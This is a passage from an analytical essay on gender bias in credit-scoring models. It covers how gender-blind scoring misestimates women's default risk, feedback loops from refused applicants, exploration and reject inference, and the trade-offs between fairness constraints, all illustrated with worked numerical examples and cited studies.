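A model can also overstate women's risk because some facts in a credit file predict default differently for women and men. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024) gives the example of property. In many countries, women are less likely than men to have land, a house or a car registered in their own name, though they may have access to such assets through their families. A model that gives formal ownership the same weight for everyone can therefore lower women's scores without reflecting their ability to repay.

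If most borrowers are men, a model's weights mainly reflect men's records. In the car-loan training data, men accounted for 847 of the 1,067 defaults. When Andreeva and Matuszyk fitted separate models for men and women, being single added 1.69 points for men and 0.83 for women, and being divorced added 2.36 for men and 1.08 for women. The model that could not see gender added 1.46 points for being single and 1.84 for being divorced, so in both cases it penalised women more heavily than their own records justified.

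These differences add up. The single applicant from the first section gets a different predicted risk from each way of building the model:

| Model | Applicant is a woman | Applicant is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-blind | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| One model with gender as an input | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Separate models for women and men | 5.1% | 16.7% |

Including gender as a single input lowers every woman's risk score by the same number of points, but the other weights still mostly describe men. Separate models for men and women replace those weights too. The 5.1% figure is a rough estimate because the women's model is based on so few defaults. Separate weights also don't help every woman, since having three or more children adds 1.11 points in the women's model, compared with 0.35 in the gender-blind one.

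The car-loan files were also less informative about women. On the test loans, the blind model's AUC was 0.79 for women and 0.91 for men, though only 55 of the women defaulted. This gap is much larger than the one Liu and Liang found in American scores, which were slightly less accurate for women. A separate model for women raised their AUC only to 0.81, so most of the gap came from the files rather than the blind model's weights.

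Chioda and colleagues studied Mexican credit-card applicants who had no credit score, so the researchers' models relied on other data, such as the phone's operating system and orders on a delivery app. Separate models for women and men approved 12.3% of the women whom a joint model refused and refused 4.0% of the women it approved. Overall, about 6% more women would get a card with separate models, and the number of men approved hardly changed. The AUC was 0.750 with separate models and 0.752 with the joint one, and about 10% of approved applicants defaulted in either case.

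In the Dominican Republic, 93% of women received higher credit scores from separate models for women and men than from a joint model, according to IPA (2019), a research organisation that studies poverty programmes. This figure does not isolate the effect of the weights, because separate models also avoid averaging women's default rates with men's.

Excluding gender can affect a model even before it is trained. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) simulated different legal rules with public data from an international online lender. Bans on using gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit. Discrimination rose in logistic regression because the gender variable was missing, and in machine-learning models because the ban changed how the developer prepares and selects the other variables.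 Rebalancing the training data by gender reduced discrimination, as the averaging equation predicts. With equal numbers of women and men, the blind prediction for a middling file would be 8% instead of 8.8%. However, a lender whose customers were still mostly men would then expect too few defaults.

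## Can a model keep its own error alive?

A gender-blind model would overstate women's risk even if the lender knew how every past applicant had repaid. Real lenders know this only for the applicants they approved, and they retrain their models on those loans. A model's past decisions therefore shape the data it later learns from, which can let some errors survive.

### What refusals hide

Suppose a lender accepts only applicants whose estimated risk of default is 10% or less, and makes 100 loans to people with an unfamiliar kind of credit file to find out how they repay. If their true risk is 12%, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten or fewer default. The lender then underestimates their risk and keeps lending to them, but roughly 120 of the next 1,000 loans will default and correct the estimate. If their true risk is 8%, there is an 18% chance that 11 or more default. The lender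 then stops lending to these applicants, so it never gets the repayment data that would correct its estimate. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) calls such mistaken refusals self-reinforcing.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that retraining after every round may not help. In their example, a tenth of applicants have features unrelated to anyone else's, so loans to other people provide no information about them. These applicants are good enough to approve, but only by a margin smaller than the standard error of the lender's first estimate. There is therefore a fixed chance that the estimate falls below the cut-off and the lender never approves any of them again. The lender's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Jiang and colleagues note that this can happen when two subgroups have little overlap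 in their features.

Women's and men's credit files overlap a great deal, and most lenders approve many women. In the three-file example, a lender with a cut-off of 8% refuses everyone with a middling file but approves women with strong files, who default at 3% instead of the predicted 4.4%. If the lender added gender to the model, it would see the error in these women's repayments. It could also better estimate the risk of the women it refuses, because a simple logistic regression assumes that women's odds of default are lower than men's by the same factor in every file. Applying that factor to the 8.8% average for middling files gives an estimate of 6.1% for women, close to their true risk of 6%. The estimate would be less accurate if women's advantage varied from file to file.

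Selective labels therefore preserve errors mainly about people the lender refuses, but researchers have measured the gaps among women who got loans. A lender that keeps lending to these women and records their gender has all the data it needs to correct their scores.

### When one group is outnumbered

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, study how a similar error can exclude an entire group, even when no employer is prejudiced and the groups are identical. In their model, *N* firms take turns to hire one worker each. Every firm sees a fixed number of candidates from a majority and a minority group. A candidate's skill is

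y = x′θ_g + ε

where *x* lists what the firm can observe, such as exam results, θ_g holds the weights that turn these facts into skill for group *g*, and ε is unpredictable. Firms share their records of everyone hired so far and estimate the weights with a separate regression for each group. This is a reasonable precaution, since a recommendation letter, for example, may need to be read differently for women and men. In the model the true weights are the same for both groups, but the firms don't know that.

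After a short initial phase in which both groups get some jobs, each firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. Komiyama and Noda measure the resulting loss by *regret*, the difference between the best available candidate and the one hired, added up over all firms:

Reg(N) = Σ (expected skill of the best candidate − expected skill of the person hired)

If each firm sees one candidate from each group, early errors in the model don't persist. Eventually a majority candidate is so weak that a firm hires the minority candidate despite her low estimate, and data on her performance improves the regression. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires produce about ten times the loss, and the average loss per hire falls towards zero.

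The result changes when a minority candidate has to beat the best of many majority candidates. If each job has more than log₂*N* majority candidates, where *N* is the number of hires (10 candidates for 1,000 hires, or 20 for a million), one of them nearly always looks better than an underrated minority candidate. Komiyama and Noda prove, for a single observable characteristic, that firms may then never hire from the minority again. The chance of this shrinks so slowly as *N* grows that regret rises almost in proportion to *N*. In their 4,000 simulations of 1,000 hires each, with two minority candidates per job, permanent exclusion was rare with two majority candidates and became more common with 10, 30 and 100.

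No single firm has a reason to fix this, because it would bear the risk of hiring a minority candidate while every later firm benefited from what it learned. Komiyama and Noda first consider a subsidy equal to the gap between a candidate's estimated skill and the highest skill that is still plausible given the data. The subsidy is large for groups that firms know little about and shrinks as they learn. Regret and the total subsidy both grow roughly with √N, and the payments never quite end. Under their *hybrid mechanism*, the subsidy ends once the gap falls below a set level, after which the natural variety among candidates produces enough minority hires. Regret still grows with √N, but the total subsidy hardly grows.

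They also examine the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. In the model, each firm interviews two candidates, one from each group, and learns something extra about both. An underrated candidate can still win the job, so permanent exclusion no longer occurs. But the rule also keeps out the second-best majority candidate, who is often stronger than the minority finalist, so regret keeps growing in proportion to *N* even after firms have learned to judge both groups. In the simulations, dropping the rule after 100 rounds reduced the loss and still made hiring fairer than having no rule.

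### From one job to many loans

A lender can approve everyone whose predicted risk is below the cut-off instead of choosing one applicant per round. A woman then does not have to beat the best of ten men, and a large number of male applicants cannot by itself shut her out. But an underrated woman also can no longer get a loan because the men she is competing with are weak. She gets one only if her own file is strong enough to make up for the model's error.

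Whether enough women pass depends on how varied applicants are and how many keep arriving. In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022), a lender that always followed its current best estimate failed to learn from a fixed pool with four unrelated types of applicant, but did better when new applicants kept arriving.

Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, extend Phelps's model over time in a way that resembles lending more closely. A firm accepts everyone whose predicted skill is above a fixed minimum, and it judges a group more accurately if it accepted many of its members in the previous round. Older data no longer count, because applicants and jobs change. If *P* is the size of the group, *q* the share accepted and *b* the speed of learning, then

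noise variance in the next round = 1 / (P × q)^b

With *P* = 12, *b* = 1, and a minimum one standard deviation above the group's average, signal reliability that starts at 0.35 rises to about 0.45, and the firm eventually accepts 6.7% of the group in every round. If reliability starts at 0.32, the firm accepts fewer people, learns less about the next applicants, accepts fewer still, and eventually accepts nobody. If the group were 10% smaller, the firm would eventually accept nobody from it at any starting reliability.

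In this spiral, the firm excludes people without underrating them, because it always knows the group's true average and how noisy its signals are. The spiral occurs only if the firm's minimum standard is above the group's average. A lender that approves most applicants is more lenient towards people it knows little about, as in Phelps's model, so noise would not drive its lending to zero.

### A wrong belief about the average

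Inaccurate statistical discrimination can produce a gap between predicted and actual outcomes among approved women. In the earlier example, the lender thinks women average 580 when they average 600. With a signal reliability γ of 0.5, its prediction for each woman is too low by (1 − γ) times that 20-point error, or 10 points. If the lender requires a prediction of at least 620, it approves 20% of women instead of 29%, and the women it approves turn out 10 points better on average than it predicted.

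If the odds of default double with every 40 points lost, women with a predicted risk of 8% would then default about 6.8% of the time. To produce the 37% difference in odds found in the European car loans, the lender would have to make a much larger mistake and place women's average about 53 points too low. That is more than the standard deviation of women's true creditworthiness in the example.

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, explain why such mistakes are hard to identify. Suppose a lender approves men with a signal of at least 640 but demands 660 from women, although the two groups are identical. Any of these lenders would do so:

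| Reason for the stricter standard | Women's average, as the lender believes | Reliability of women's signals, as the lender believes | Minimum prediction for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of lending to women | 600 | 0.5 | 630 |
| Wrong belief about their average | 580 | 0.5 | 620 |
| Wrong belief about their signals | 600 | 0.33 | 620 |

The three lenders make the same decision on every applicant, so approval records cannot distinguish them. Repayment records don't help either, because all three lend to the same women. Bohren and colleagues prove that comparing how well marginal women and marginal men repay can rule out accurate statistical discrimination, but cannot distinguish dislike from a false belief. Even so, researchers who find that marginal women repay better often conclude that the lender is prejudiced.

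Researchers often assume that the beliefs behind discrimination are accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether discrimination came from taste or from beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

One solution is to ask people what they believe. Bohren and colleagues had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions, then asked another 577 to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles listing age, gender, country and a few trivial facts, and said how much they would pay to hire each worker. A successful hire earned the employer one cent per correct answer, so wages are directly comparable with the number of correct answers.

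| Average difference | Men minus women | Indians minus Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offered, in cents | 1.05 | 2.14 |
| Questions answered correctly | 3.32 | −0.65 |
| Correct answers that employers expected | 1.89 | 2.72 |

The employers' beliefs fully explain why Indians earned more without performing better. Someone who saw only wages and performance would infer a prejudice in favour of Indians. Women's wages were also closer to men's than their performance justified, by 2.27 cents, and beliefs explain all but 0.84 cents of that. Without data on beliefs, the 2.27 cents might look like prejudice against men.

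The employers then learned each group's true average and judged ten more profiles. The premium for Indians halved. Employers had been too optimistic about women, so the gap between men and women widened by 0.64 cents, although this change was only marginally significant. Accurate information would help women in lending only if lenders had been too pessimistic about them. At the Asian lender described earlier, employees' beliefs favoured women, so we cannot assume that lenders are too pessimistic.

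Bohren and colleagues also suggest giving decision-makers more signals of the same kind. In the lending example, one signal with a reliability of 0.5 leaves every woman 10 points short. Five independent signals of the same quality would raise the reliability to 0.83 and cut the shortfall to 3.3 points, whereas a penalty that came from dislike would not shrink.

A gender-blind model contains no belief about women, but it uses the combined average for women and men, so it treats women the way a lender who was wrong about their average would.

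### Can competition remove the error?

Aigner and Cain expected firms with mistaken beliefs to lose out to competitors, and the same assumption appears in economic defences of credit scoring. Herrine's *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* describes the standard model, in which competition drives out lenders that discriminate. But a rival can profit from an underrated woman only if it knows she is underrated. If lenders have refused all women like her, none of them knows. A lender that pays to find out cannot keep the discovery private for long, because her repayments go into a credit file that other lenders can read. The same problem discourages Komiyama and Noda's firms from experimenting.

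Good results may fail to correct a false belief when something else can explain them. In Echenique and Li (2025), *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, an evaluator holds a fixed, false belief about a group's ability but learns how much its members gain from effort. Suppose ability contributes 10 to a woman's average result and effort contributes 5. An evaluator who is certain that her ability contributes only 8 will see a result of 15 and attribute the other 7 to effort. This explanation fits the data perfectly, so more results of the same kind will not change it. Echenique and Li find that closer assessment reduces the distortion, but their model assumes that the belief about ability stays fixed.

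A lender could attribute women's good repayment to small loans or close supervision rather than to their reliability as borrowers. Its predictions would be accurate as long as the terms stayed the same, but it would underrate women who asked for larger loans. This describes a stubborn loan officer better than it describes a statistical model. If a regression includes gender, its estimate for women is not fixed and will change when they repay.

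Evidence from a real market suggests that wrong beliefs fade when people get a chance to disprove them. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, studied drivers on BlaBlaCar, a French service for booking seats in private cars on long trips. New drivers from ethnic minorities earned 11.6% less than similar drivers from the majority, but the gap was no longer detectable after about twenty reviews. Lambin and Palikot estimate from passengers' choices that passengers expected new minority drivers to merit 3.06 out of 5 for quality, whereas those who rode with them gave an average grade of 4.92.

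A rail strike in 2018 tested whether the reviews themselves closed the gap. It filled cars that might otherwise have had empty seats, so drivers gathered reviews faster. Those who drove on strike days earned more afterwards, and the gain was 61% larger for minority drivers. Minority drivers also priced their first rides lower than others did, in effect giving up income for the chance to prove themselves.

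The correction helped individual drivers more than newcomers as a group. The platform had existed since 2006, yet new minority drivers still faced low expectations in data from 2017 to 2019. An underrated borrower who is refused a loan is worse off than an underrated driver, because she has no equivalent of a cheap first ride. Competition also cannot correct a gender-blind score when the law forbids all lenders to use gender.

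### How refusals change the file

A refusal keeps information out of the lender's training data, and it can also change the applicant's own file, which other lenders will later see. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) treats these effects as separate feedback loops, since retraining a model on better data would not repair a person's credit history.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a simple rule for the second loop. A borrower's score rises by b⁺ if she repays, falls if she defaults, and stays the same if the lender refuses her. With b⁻ as the (negative) change after a default and *p* as her true risk, a loan changes her score on average by

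(1 − p) × b⁺ + p × b⁻

Suppose repaying a loan adds 5 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 60. A woman with a true default risk of 5% would gain 1.75 points on average from each loan. If the lender thinks her risk is 8.5% and refuses her, she gains nothing, while the score of an equally safe man who gets loans rises on average. For a woman whose true risk is 8.5%, a loan would lower her score slightly on average. The break-even risk is 7.7%, so refusals hold down the scores of the safest applicants the most.

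This loop could help explain why women default less than men with the same file, which gender-blindness leaves unexplained. If lenders have refused creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, some of those women will have weaker files than their behaviour warrants. They would then repay better than men whose files look the same.

Credit limits can have a similar effect. Herrine reports that payment history makes up 35% of a typical American FICO score, current debt 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, and the types of credit used and recent applications 10% each. The debt component depends partly on how much of their available credit people use. A woman who owes $500 on a card with a $1,000 limit is using 50% of it. A man who owes the same amount on a card with a $2,500 limit is using 20%, so he will usually look safer. Herrine adds that a bad file can make insurance more expensive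 and jobs harder to get, both of which make the next loan harder to repay.

There is little evidence that this happens to women in particular. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *Equitable AI Challenge*, argue that credit histories, asset ownership and formal earnings understate women's creditworthiness because credit markets have historically excluded women. People without a credit history cannot get a conventional score at all, which Chioda and colleagues say creates a cycle of exclusion. They did not measure how much of women's disadvantage came from earlier refusals. Default was harder to predict for women than for men in the European car-loan files, and the Apple Card investigation found spouses with very different credit histories, but neither result shows that refusals or low limits were the cause. To test this, a study would have to follow women and men with equal initial creditworthiness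 and compare how their limits and scores changed.

### Trial loans and their cost

A lender can break the first loop by *exploration*, which means approving some applicants whom the model would refuse, in order to learn whether they repay. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021) uses a simple version of the lender's choice, in which a repaid loan earns one unit, a default loses one, and a refusal earns nothing and leaves the lender not knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. An approval therefore has value beyond its immediate profit, because the lender can use its outcome to improve later decisions.

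Suppose a model predicts that 8% of a group will default, but the true rate is 6%. A lender needs about 1,300 trial loans to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting the same gap between women and men, when neither rate is known in advance, takes about 2,550 loans to each group.

The cost may be smaller than it looks from these numbers. Suppose a lender breaks even at a default risk of 8%, earning $80 on each $1,000 loan that a borrower repays and losing $920 on each default. If the 1,300 women in the trial turn out to have a 10% risk, the lender loses about $20 per loan, or $26,000 in total, and stops. If their risk is 6%, it earns $26,000 during the trial and another $20 on every similar loan afterwards. But the lender may have to wait years for the outcomes, and women who default during the trial will have worse credit files.

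Approving refused applicants at random is wasteful because it gives as many loans to familiar kinds of applicant as to unfamiliar ones. Jiang and colleagues instead subtract a margin for uncertainty from each applicant's estimated risk. Suppose the cut-off is 8% and two kinds of applicant both have an estimated risk of 9%. The first estimate comes from 10,000 loans and has a standard error of 0.3 points, while the second comes from 200 loans and has a standard error of 2 points. If the lender subtracts one standard error from each, it refuses the first kind at 8.7% and approves the second at 7%. As it makes more loans to the second kind, the margin shrinks and the exploration ends by itself. Jiang and colleagues prove that halving the average loss takes about four times as many rounds with their method. Their best guarantee for a lender that learns from one initial batch of loans and then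 stops updating requires eight times as many.

Exploration doesn't always beat following the current estimate. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filters by Sculley in which following the estimate did better than making random exceptions. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, there is a reason to concentrate trial loans in a short period if old data lose their value. Making 100 loans at once can then make a lender much better at judging a group, while making one loan in each of 100 rounds may never do so.

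A gender-blind model averages men and women together, and none of these methods corrects that, even with more loans. Exploration can reveal that women are underrated, but only if someone records gender and compares the results for men and women.

### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders often try to avoid the cost of trial loans by using *reject inference*, which estimates whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses a model trained on approved loans to label some refused applicants as likely to repay or default, then retrains the model with those labels. This method worked better than earlier ones on real credit data. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) tests more elaborate methods on loans from LendingClub and the bank Santander.

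When a lender uses a model's predictions to fill in outcomes for refused applicants, it learns nothing new about how they would have repaid. If the model wrongly gives refused women an 8% risk of default and the lender fills in 80 defaults for every 1,000 of them, retraining will return 8% again. The larger data set will only make the estimate look more certain. Reject inference, which estimates outcomes for refused applicants, can help when approved and refused applicants with similar files repay similarly, but the lender needs to check whether they do.

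Blattner and Nelson measured the risk of refused mortgage applicants by looking at their repayments on other debts. This gives a lender real outcomes without trial loans, although a person may treat a credit card differently from a mortgage. It is least useful for women whom every lender has refused, since they have no other loans to observe. For these applicants, Chioda and colleagues suggest that a lender could initially lend to everyone, as the Asian company did for a month.

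## Which fairness constraints correct the error?

A lender or regulator could respond to a gender-blind model's error with a fairness constraint, a condition that a model's scores or decisions must meet for women and men alike. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, count more than twenty definitions of fairness in the machine-learning literature and find no consensus on which to prefer. The choice matters because some constraints would stop a lender from correcting women's scores.

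### Two constraints that the blind model already meets

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve women and men at the same rate:

P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man)

Equal opportunity compares only the applicants who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, woman) = P(approved | would repay, man)

Calibration within groups applies to scores, not decisions: at every predicted risk, women and men must both default at the predicted rate.

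In the three-file example, 300 women and 700 men apply, and a blind model with a cut-off of 8% approves only strong files. It approves 120 women and 280 men, or 40% of each group, so it meets demographic parity exactly. It also nearly meets equal opportunity, since it approves 41.5% of the women who would repay (on average, 116.4 of 280.8) and 42.2% of the men who would repay (266 of 630).

Other common constraints don't expose the error either. Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also requires that women and men who would default get loans at the same rate. Here those rates are 18.8% and 20%. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes conditional demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates for women and men with the same credit score. Any lender that uses the same cut-off for everyone meets this requirement, however wrong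 the scores are.

The model violates only calibration within groups. It predicts default rates of 4.4%, 8.8% and 18.2% for women who default at 3%, 6% and 14%. To correct this, the lender can predict for each applicant the default rate of people with the same file and gender. It then approves the 120 women with middling files as well. The table shows the effect for the lender in the trial-loan example, which earns $80 on a repaid loan of $1,000 and loses $920 on a default.

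| Lender's rule | Women approved | Men approved | Approved among women who would repay | Approved among men who would repay | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind scores, cut-off of 8% | 40% | 40% | 41.5% | 42.2% | $14,400 |
| Corrected scores, cut-off of 8% | 80% | 40% | 81.6% | 42.2% | $16,800 |
| Approve all strong and middling files | 80% | 80% | 81.6% | 82.2% | $11,200 |

The correction violates demographic parity and equal opportunity by a wide margin. If a regulator insisted on demographic parity, the lender could restore it by approving 280 men with a 10% risk or by refusing the 120 women again. Refusing the women costs less, so even a lender with perfectly accurate scores would go back to the blind model's decisions. Equal opportunity has almost the same effect. The cheapest way to meet it exactly is to approve everyone with a strong file plus two or three of the 120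 women.

### What calibration leaves open

Calibration within groups is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose the lender ignores the files and gives every woman a predicted risk of 6.4% and every man 10%, the true average for each group. These scores are calibrated, but with a cut-off of 8%, the lender would approve all the women, including 60 with a 14% risk, and refuse all the men, including 280 with a 5% risk.

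A lender using a calibrated score can still refuse the women whom the blind model wrongly refused. If it gives women with middling and weak files the same score, matching their combined default rate of 8.7%, it refuses them all. Approval rates are again 40% for each group, but 120 women with a 6% risk of default still get no loan. The lender therefore has to match predictions to women's own repayment and use everything in the file that helps predict it.

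Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can produce different default rates among borrowers. With corrected scores, 4.5% of approved women and 5% of approved men default, which is another instance of the inframarginality problem.

Because of selective labels, calibration is also easier to check than equal opportunity: a lender can test it on approved applicants alone.

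### Why the constraints conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict extends beyond one example. They combine calibration within groups with two balance conditions. The average score of people who repay must be the same in each group, and so must the average score of people who default. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same default rate.

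The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let μ be a group's default rate, *a* the average predicted risk of its members who repay, and *b* the average for those who default. If the scores are calibrated, the average prediction in the group equals μ, so

μ = (1 − μ)a + μb

The balance conditions require *a* and *b* to be the same for women and men. If μ differs between them, the equation can hold for both only when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which means the model predicts perfectly who will default.

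In the three-file example, the corrected scores are far from balanced. Women who repay have an average predicted risk of 6.2%, compared with 9.7% for men who repay. The average for men who repay is even higher than the 8.9% average for women who default.

Chouldechova derived a similar result for decisions. Her subject was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's maker answered that a high rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova showed why. In lending terms, with *d* as a group's default rate and *v* as the default rate among those approved,

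share of defaulters approved = (1 − d)/d × v/(1 − v) × share of repayers approved

If approved women and men default at the same rate, and the lender approves the same share of the women and men who would repay, it must still approve different shares of those who would default whenever the two groups' overall default rates differ. With overall default rates of 6.4% for women and 10% for men, the lender would have to approve 1.6 times as large a share of the women who would default as of the men who would default.

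Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when default rates are nearly equal, all three conditions can nearly hold. The conflict would hardly matter for the American mortgages, where the comparable risks were 5.8% and 6%, but it matters more for the car loans.

### The case for equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity as an improvement on demographic parity. They argued that a lender can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully among men and approving women at random, as long as the approval rates match. They also argued that if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity forbids even a perfect model that approves exactly the people who will repay, while equal opportunity always allows it.

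"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" mainly argues that the lender should bear the losses caused by poor information. If a lender can't recognise good borrowers in one group, equal opportunity makes it approve more of that group anyway, and it loses money until it collects better data. Without the constraint, the lender turns down good borrowers in that group instead.

This argument has force even when women are underrated. After the correction, among people who would repay, a man has a 42% chance of getting a loan and a woman has an 82% chance. About 252 men with middling files would have repaid but are refused because other men with the same files default. They have the same complaint as the creditworthy women in Phelps's model. But I do not think their complaint justifies the constraint here, because a profit-seeking lender will respond by refusing women.

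Hardt and colleagues tested the constraints on American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. They compared a lender's profit under each constraint with the maximum profit, earned by a lender free to set a separate cut-off for each race. A single cut-off kept 99.3% of the maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equal opportunity cost lenders much less than equalized odds or demographic parity, but the researchers did not test whether any group's scores were too low. Hurlin and colleagues report that *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) recommends equalized odds for lenders because it accounts for the different costs of each kind of mistake. The blind model in the three-file example would also come close to meeting equalized odds.

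Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that all constraints of this kind, including calibration, are limited because they use only the score, the group and the outcome. One lender might lower women's predicted risk because they are women, and another because it has measured the savings that make them safer. The two lenders could produce identical statistics, although many people would judge them differently.

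### Adding gender to the model

The simplest way to correct women's scores is to add gender as an input. Caire and Fernandez Vidal report that AB Bank Zambia did this in 2019. From 2012 to 2019, 5% of the bank's small loans to women went bad, compared with 7% of those to men. Its new scorecard used 14 characteristics, including gender, and gave women extra points. Over the next three years, the bank made more than 16,500 loans with the scorecard. Women's share rose from 57% to 60%, and the share of loans that went bad was 3.5% for both loans to women and loans to men.

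Equal default rates among borrowers are encouraging but don't prove calibration. The rise in women's share may have other causes, since the bank did not run a blind scorecard for comparison. The fall in bad loans has little to do with gender, because riskier applicants whom the scorecard rejected often went through a longer, traditional assessment, and their loans are not in these figures.

Adding a single gender variable to a credit model may be too crude. In Financial Alliance for Women's *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring*, the economist Sean Higgins compares this to predicting deaths. Men's mortality rises sharply at around age 20, much more than women's. A model that subtracts the same amount for women at every age is therefore wrong at 20, and has to let the effect of age differ between women and men.

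Separate models allow this for every variable at once. Caire and Fernandez Vidal compared the options on 15,138 buy-now-pay-later loans from TymeBank in South Africa, where 6.4% of women's loans and 8.1% of men's went bad. They asked how many of these borrowers a lender could have kept if it wanted only 5% of its loans to go bad.

| Approach | Women approved | Men approved | All approved | Bad loans, women | Bad loans, men |
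|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model, one cut-off | 78.6% | 78.9% | 78.7% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| Gender as an input, one cut-off | 84.6% | 75.4% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Blind model, separate cut-offs | 88.5% | 68.7% | 82.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Separate models and cut-offs | 89.6% | 69.7% | 83.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The blind model again comes within a fraction of a point of demographic parity. Every alternative approves more women and more people overall at the same total risk. Most of the gain comes from using gender at all, and separate models for men and women add only about one percentage point to the gain from changing the cut-offs.

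However, the separate cut-offs can hold marginal women and men to different standards, because Caire and Fernandez Vidal chose them so that loans to both groups would go bad at the same average rate. In the three-file example, a lender that wanted 5% of each group's borrowers to default would approve 13 women with weak files, whose risk is 14%, while refusing men whose risk is 10%. Part of the gain for women at TymeBank could come from approving women who are riskier than some of the men refused. A lender that wants one standard for everyone should correct the scores and keep a single cut-off.

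### Do separate models add anything?

The Mexican credit-card study is a better test of separate models because its joint model already used gender. Chioda and colleagues studied 123,042 cardholders, 38% of them women, and counted anyone more than 60 days overdue as a defaulter. With a cut-off of 20%, separate models raised the share of women approved by 3.5 percentage points and hardly changed the share of men approved.

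Chioda and colleagues conclude that separate models are fairer to women with no real loss of accuracy or increase in defaults, but the figures give some reason to doubt this. The AUC for women fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.740, so the women's model did not rank women better. The default rate among approved borrowers also rose from 9.8% to 10.2%. For every 10,000 people in the data, there were about 120 more borrowers and 34 more defaults, a ratio of 28%, which is well above the lender's own limit of 20%. This ratio is imprecise because the published figures are rounded and some borrowers also lost their cards, but it is higher than one would expect if the separate models had mainly found safe women whom the joint model had missed.

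The study does not compare predicted and actual default among women under each model. Without that comparison, more approvals could mean either that the joint model overstated women's risk or that the women's model understates it.

Later versions give the result less prominence. Chioda and colleagues move it to an appendix in their 2025 slides, and the abstract of their revised paper, forthcoming in the Journal of Financial Economics, does not mention gender. The slides add a possible mechanism. Among people with the fewest orders on the delivery app, data on those orders supplied 48% of the 25 most important variables in the women's model and 28% in the men's. But the slides' gender comparison still uses models with an AUC of about 0.75, while the newer default model reaches 0.796, so the benefit of training separate versions of the newer model for women and men is unknown.

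In preliminary results from the Dominican Republic study mentioned earlier, Higgins reported that about 80% of women scored higher under separate models for men and women than under one model that included gender. We can infer little from this about how much women gained as a group. If both models were calibrated for women, their average predictions for women would have to be the same, so the average loss among the other 20% would be four times the average gain among the 80%. If women's average prediction improved, at least one of the models predicted that average incorrectly.

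### Training with gender, then averaging it out

A lender that is not allowed to treat women and men differently could still use gender during training. Hurlin and colleagues describe a method that Pope and Sydnor published in 2011. The lender first fits a model that includes gender, so that the other variables don't act as proxies for it. It then predicts using only the other variables, which amounts to giving everyone the same value for gender.

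In the earlier example with nurses, the blind model predicted 7% for nurses with middling files and 9.25% for other people with middling files. Training with gender shows that nursing itself has no effect, so everyone with a middling file now gets 8.8%. The 60 women who are nurses lose their loans because nursing no longer serves as a proxy for gender. The prediction for the other 60 women falls slightly but stays above the cut-off.

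The car-loan weights suggest a similar effect in real data. If everyone received 27% of the deduction for being a woman, a widow in a neutral occupation would start at −6.34 instead of the blind model's −6.50, and her predicted odds of default would rise by about 17%. A married woman in a mostly male occupation would gain slightly, going from −7.74 to −7.79. The method stops a lender from treating people differently because their files look typical of women or men, but it cannot restore an advantage that women have over men with the same file, because it gives both the same score.

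### Fairness methods tested on lending data

Recent tests mostly measure approval rates and error rates, so they can't show whether a method corrects the scores of an underrated group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers eight fields, including loans from LendingClub. It reports up to four measures for each: the gap in approval rates, their ratio, the gap in error rates and the loss of accuracy. It treats a gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable and a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but notes that neither is a legal standard for lending. In the three-file example, the blind model would pass with a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1, while the corrected model would fail with a gap of 0.4 and a ratio of 0.5.

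*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a lender in southern Europe and compared ethnic and socioeconomic groups, not women and men. A logistic regression without sensitive variables approved the disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of the others. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792 instead of 0.734, but the ratio fell to 0.58. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model when its predictions reveal the group, reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765.

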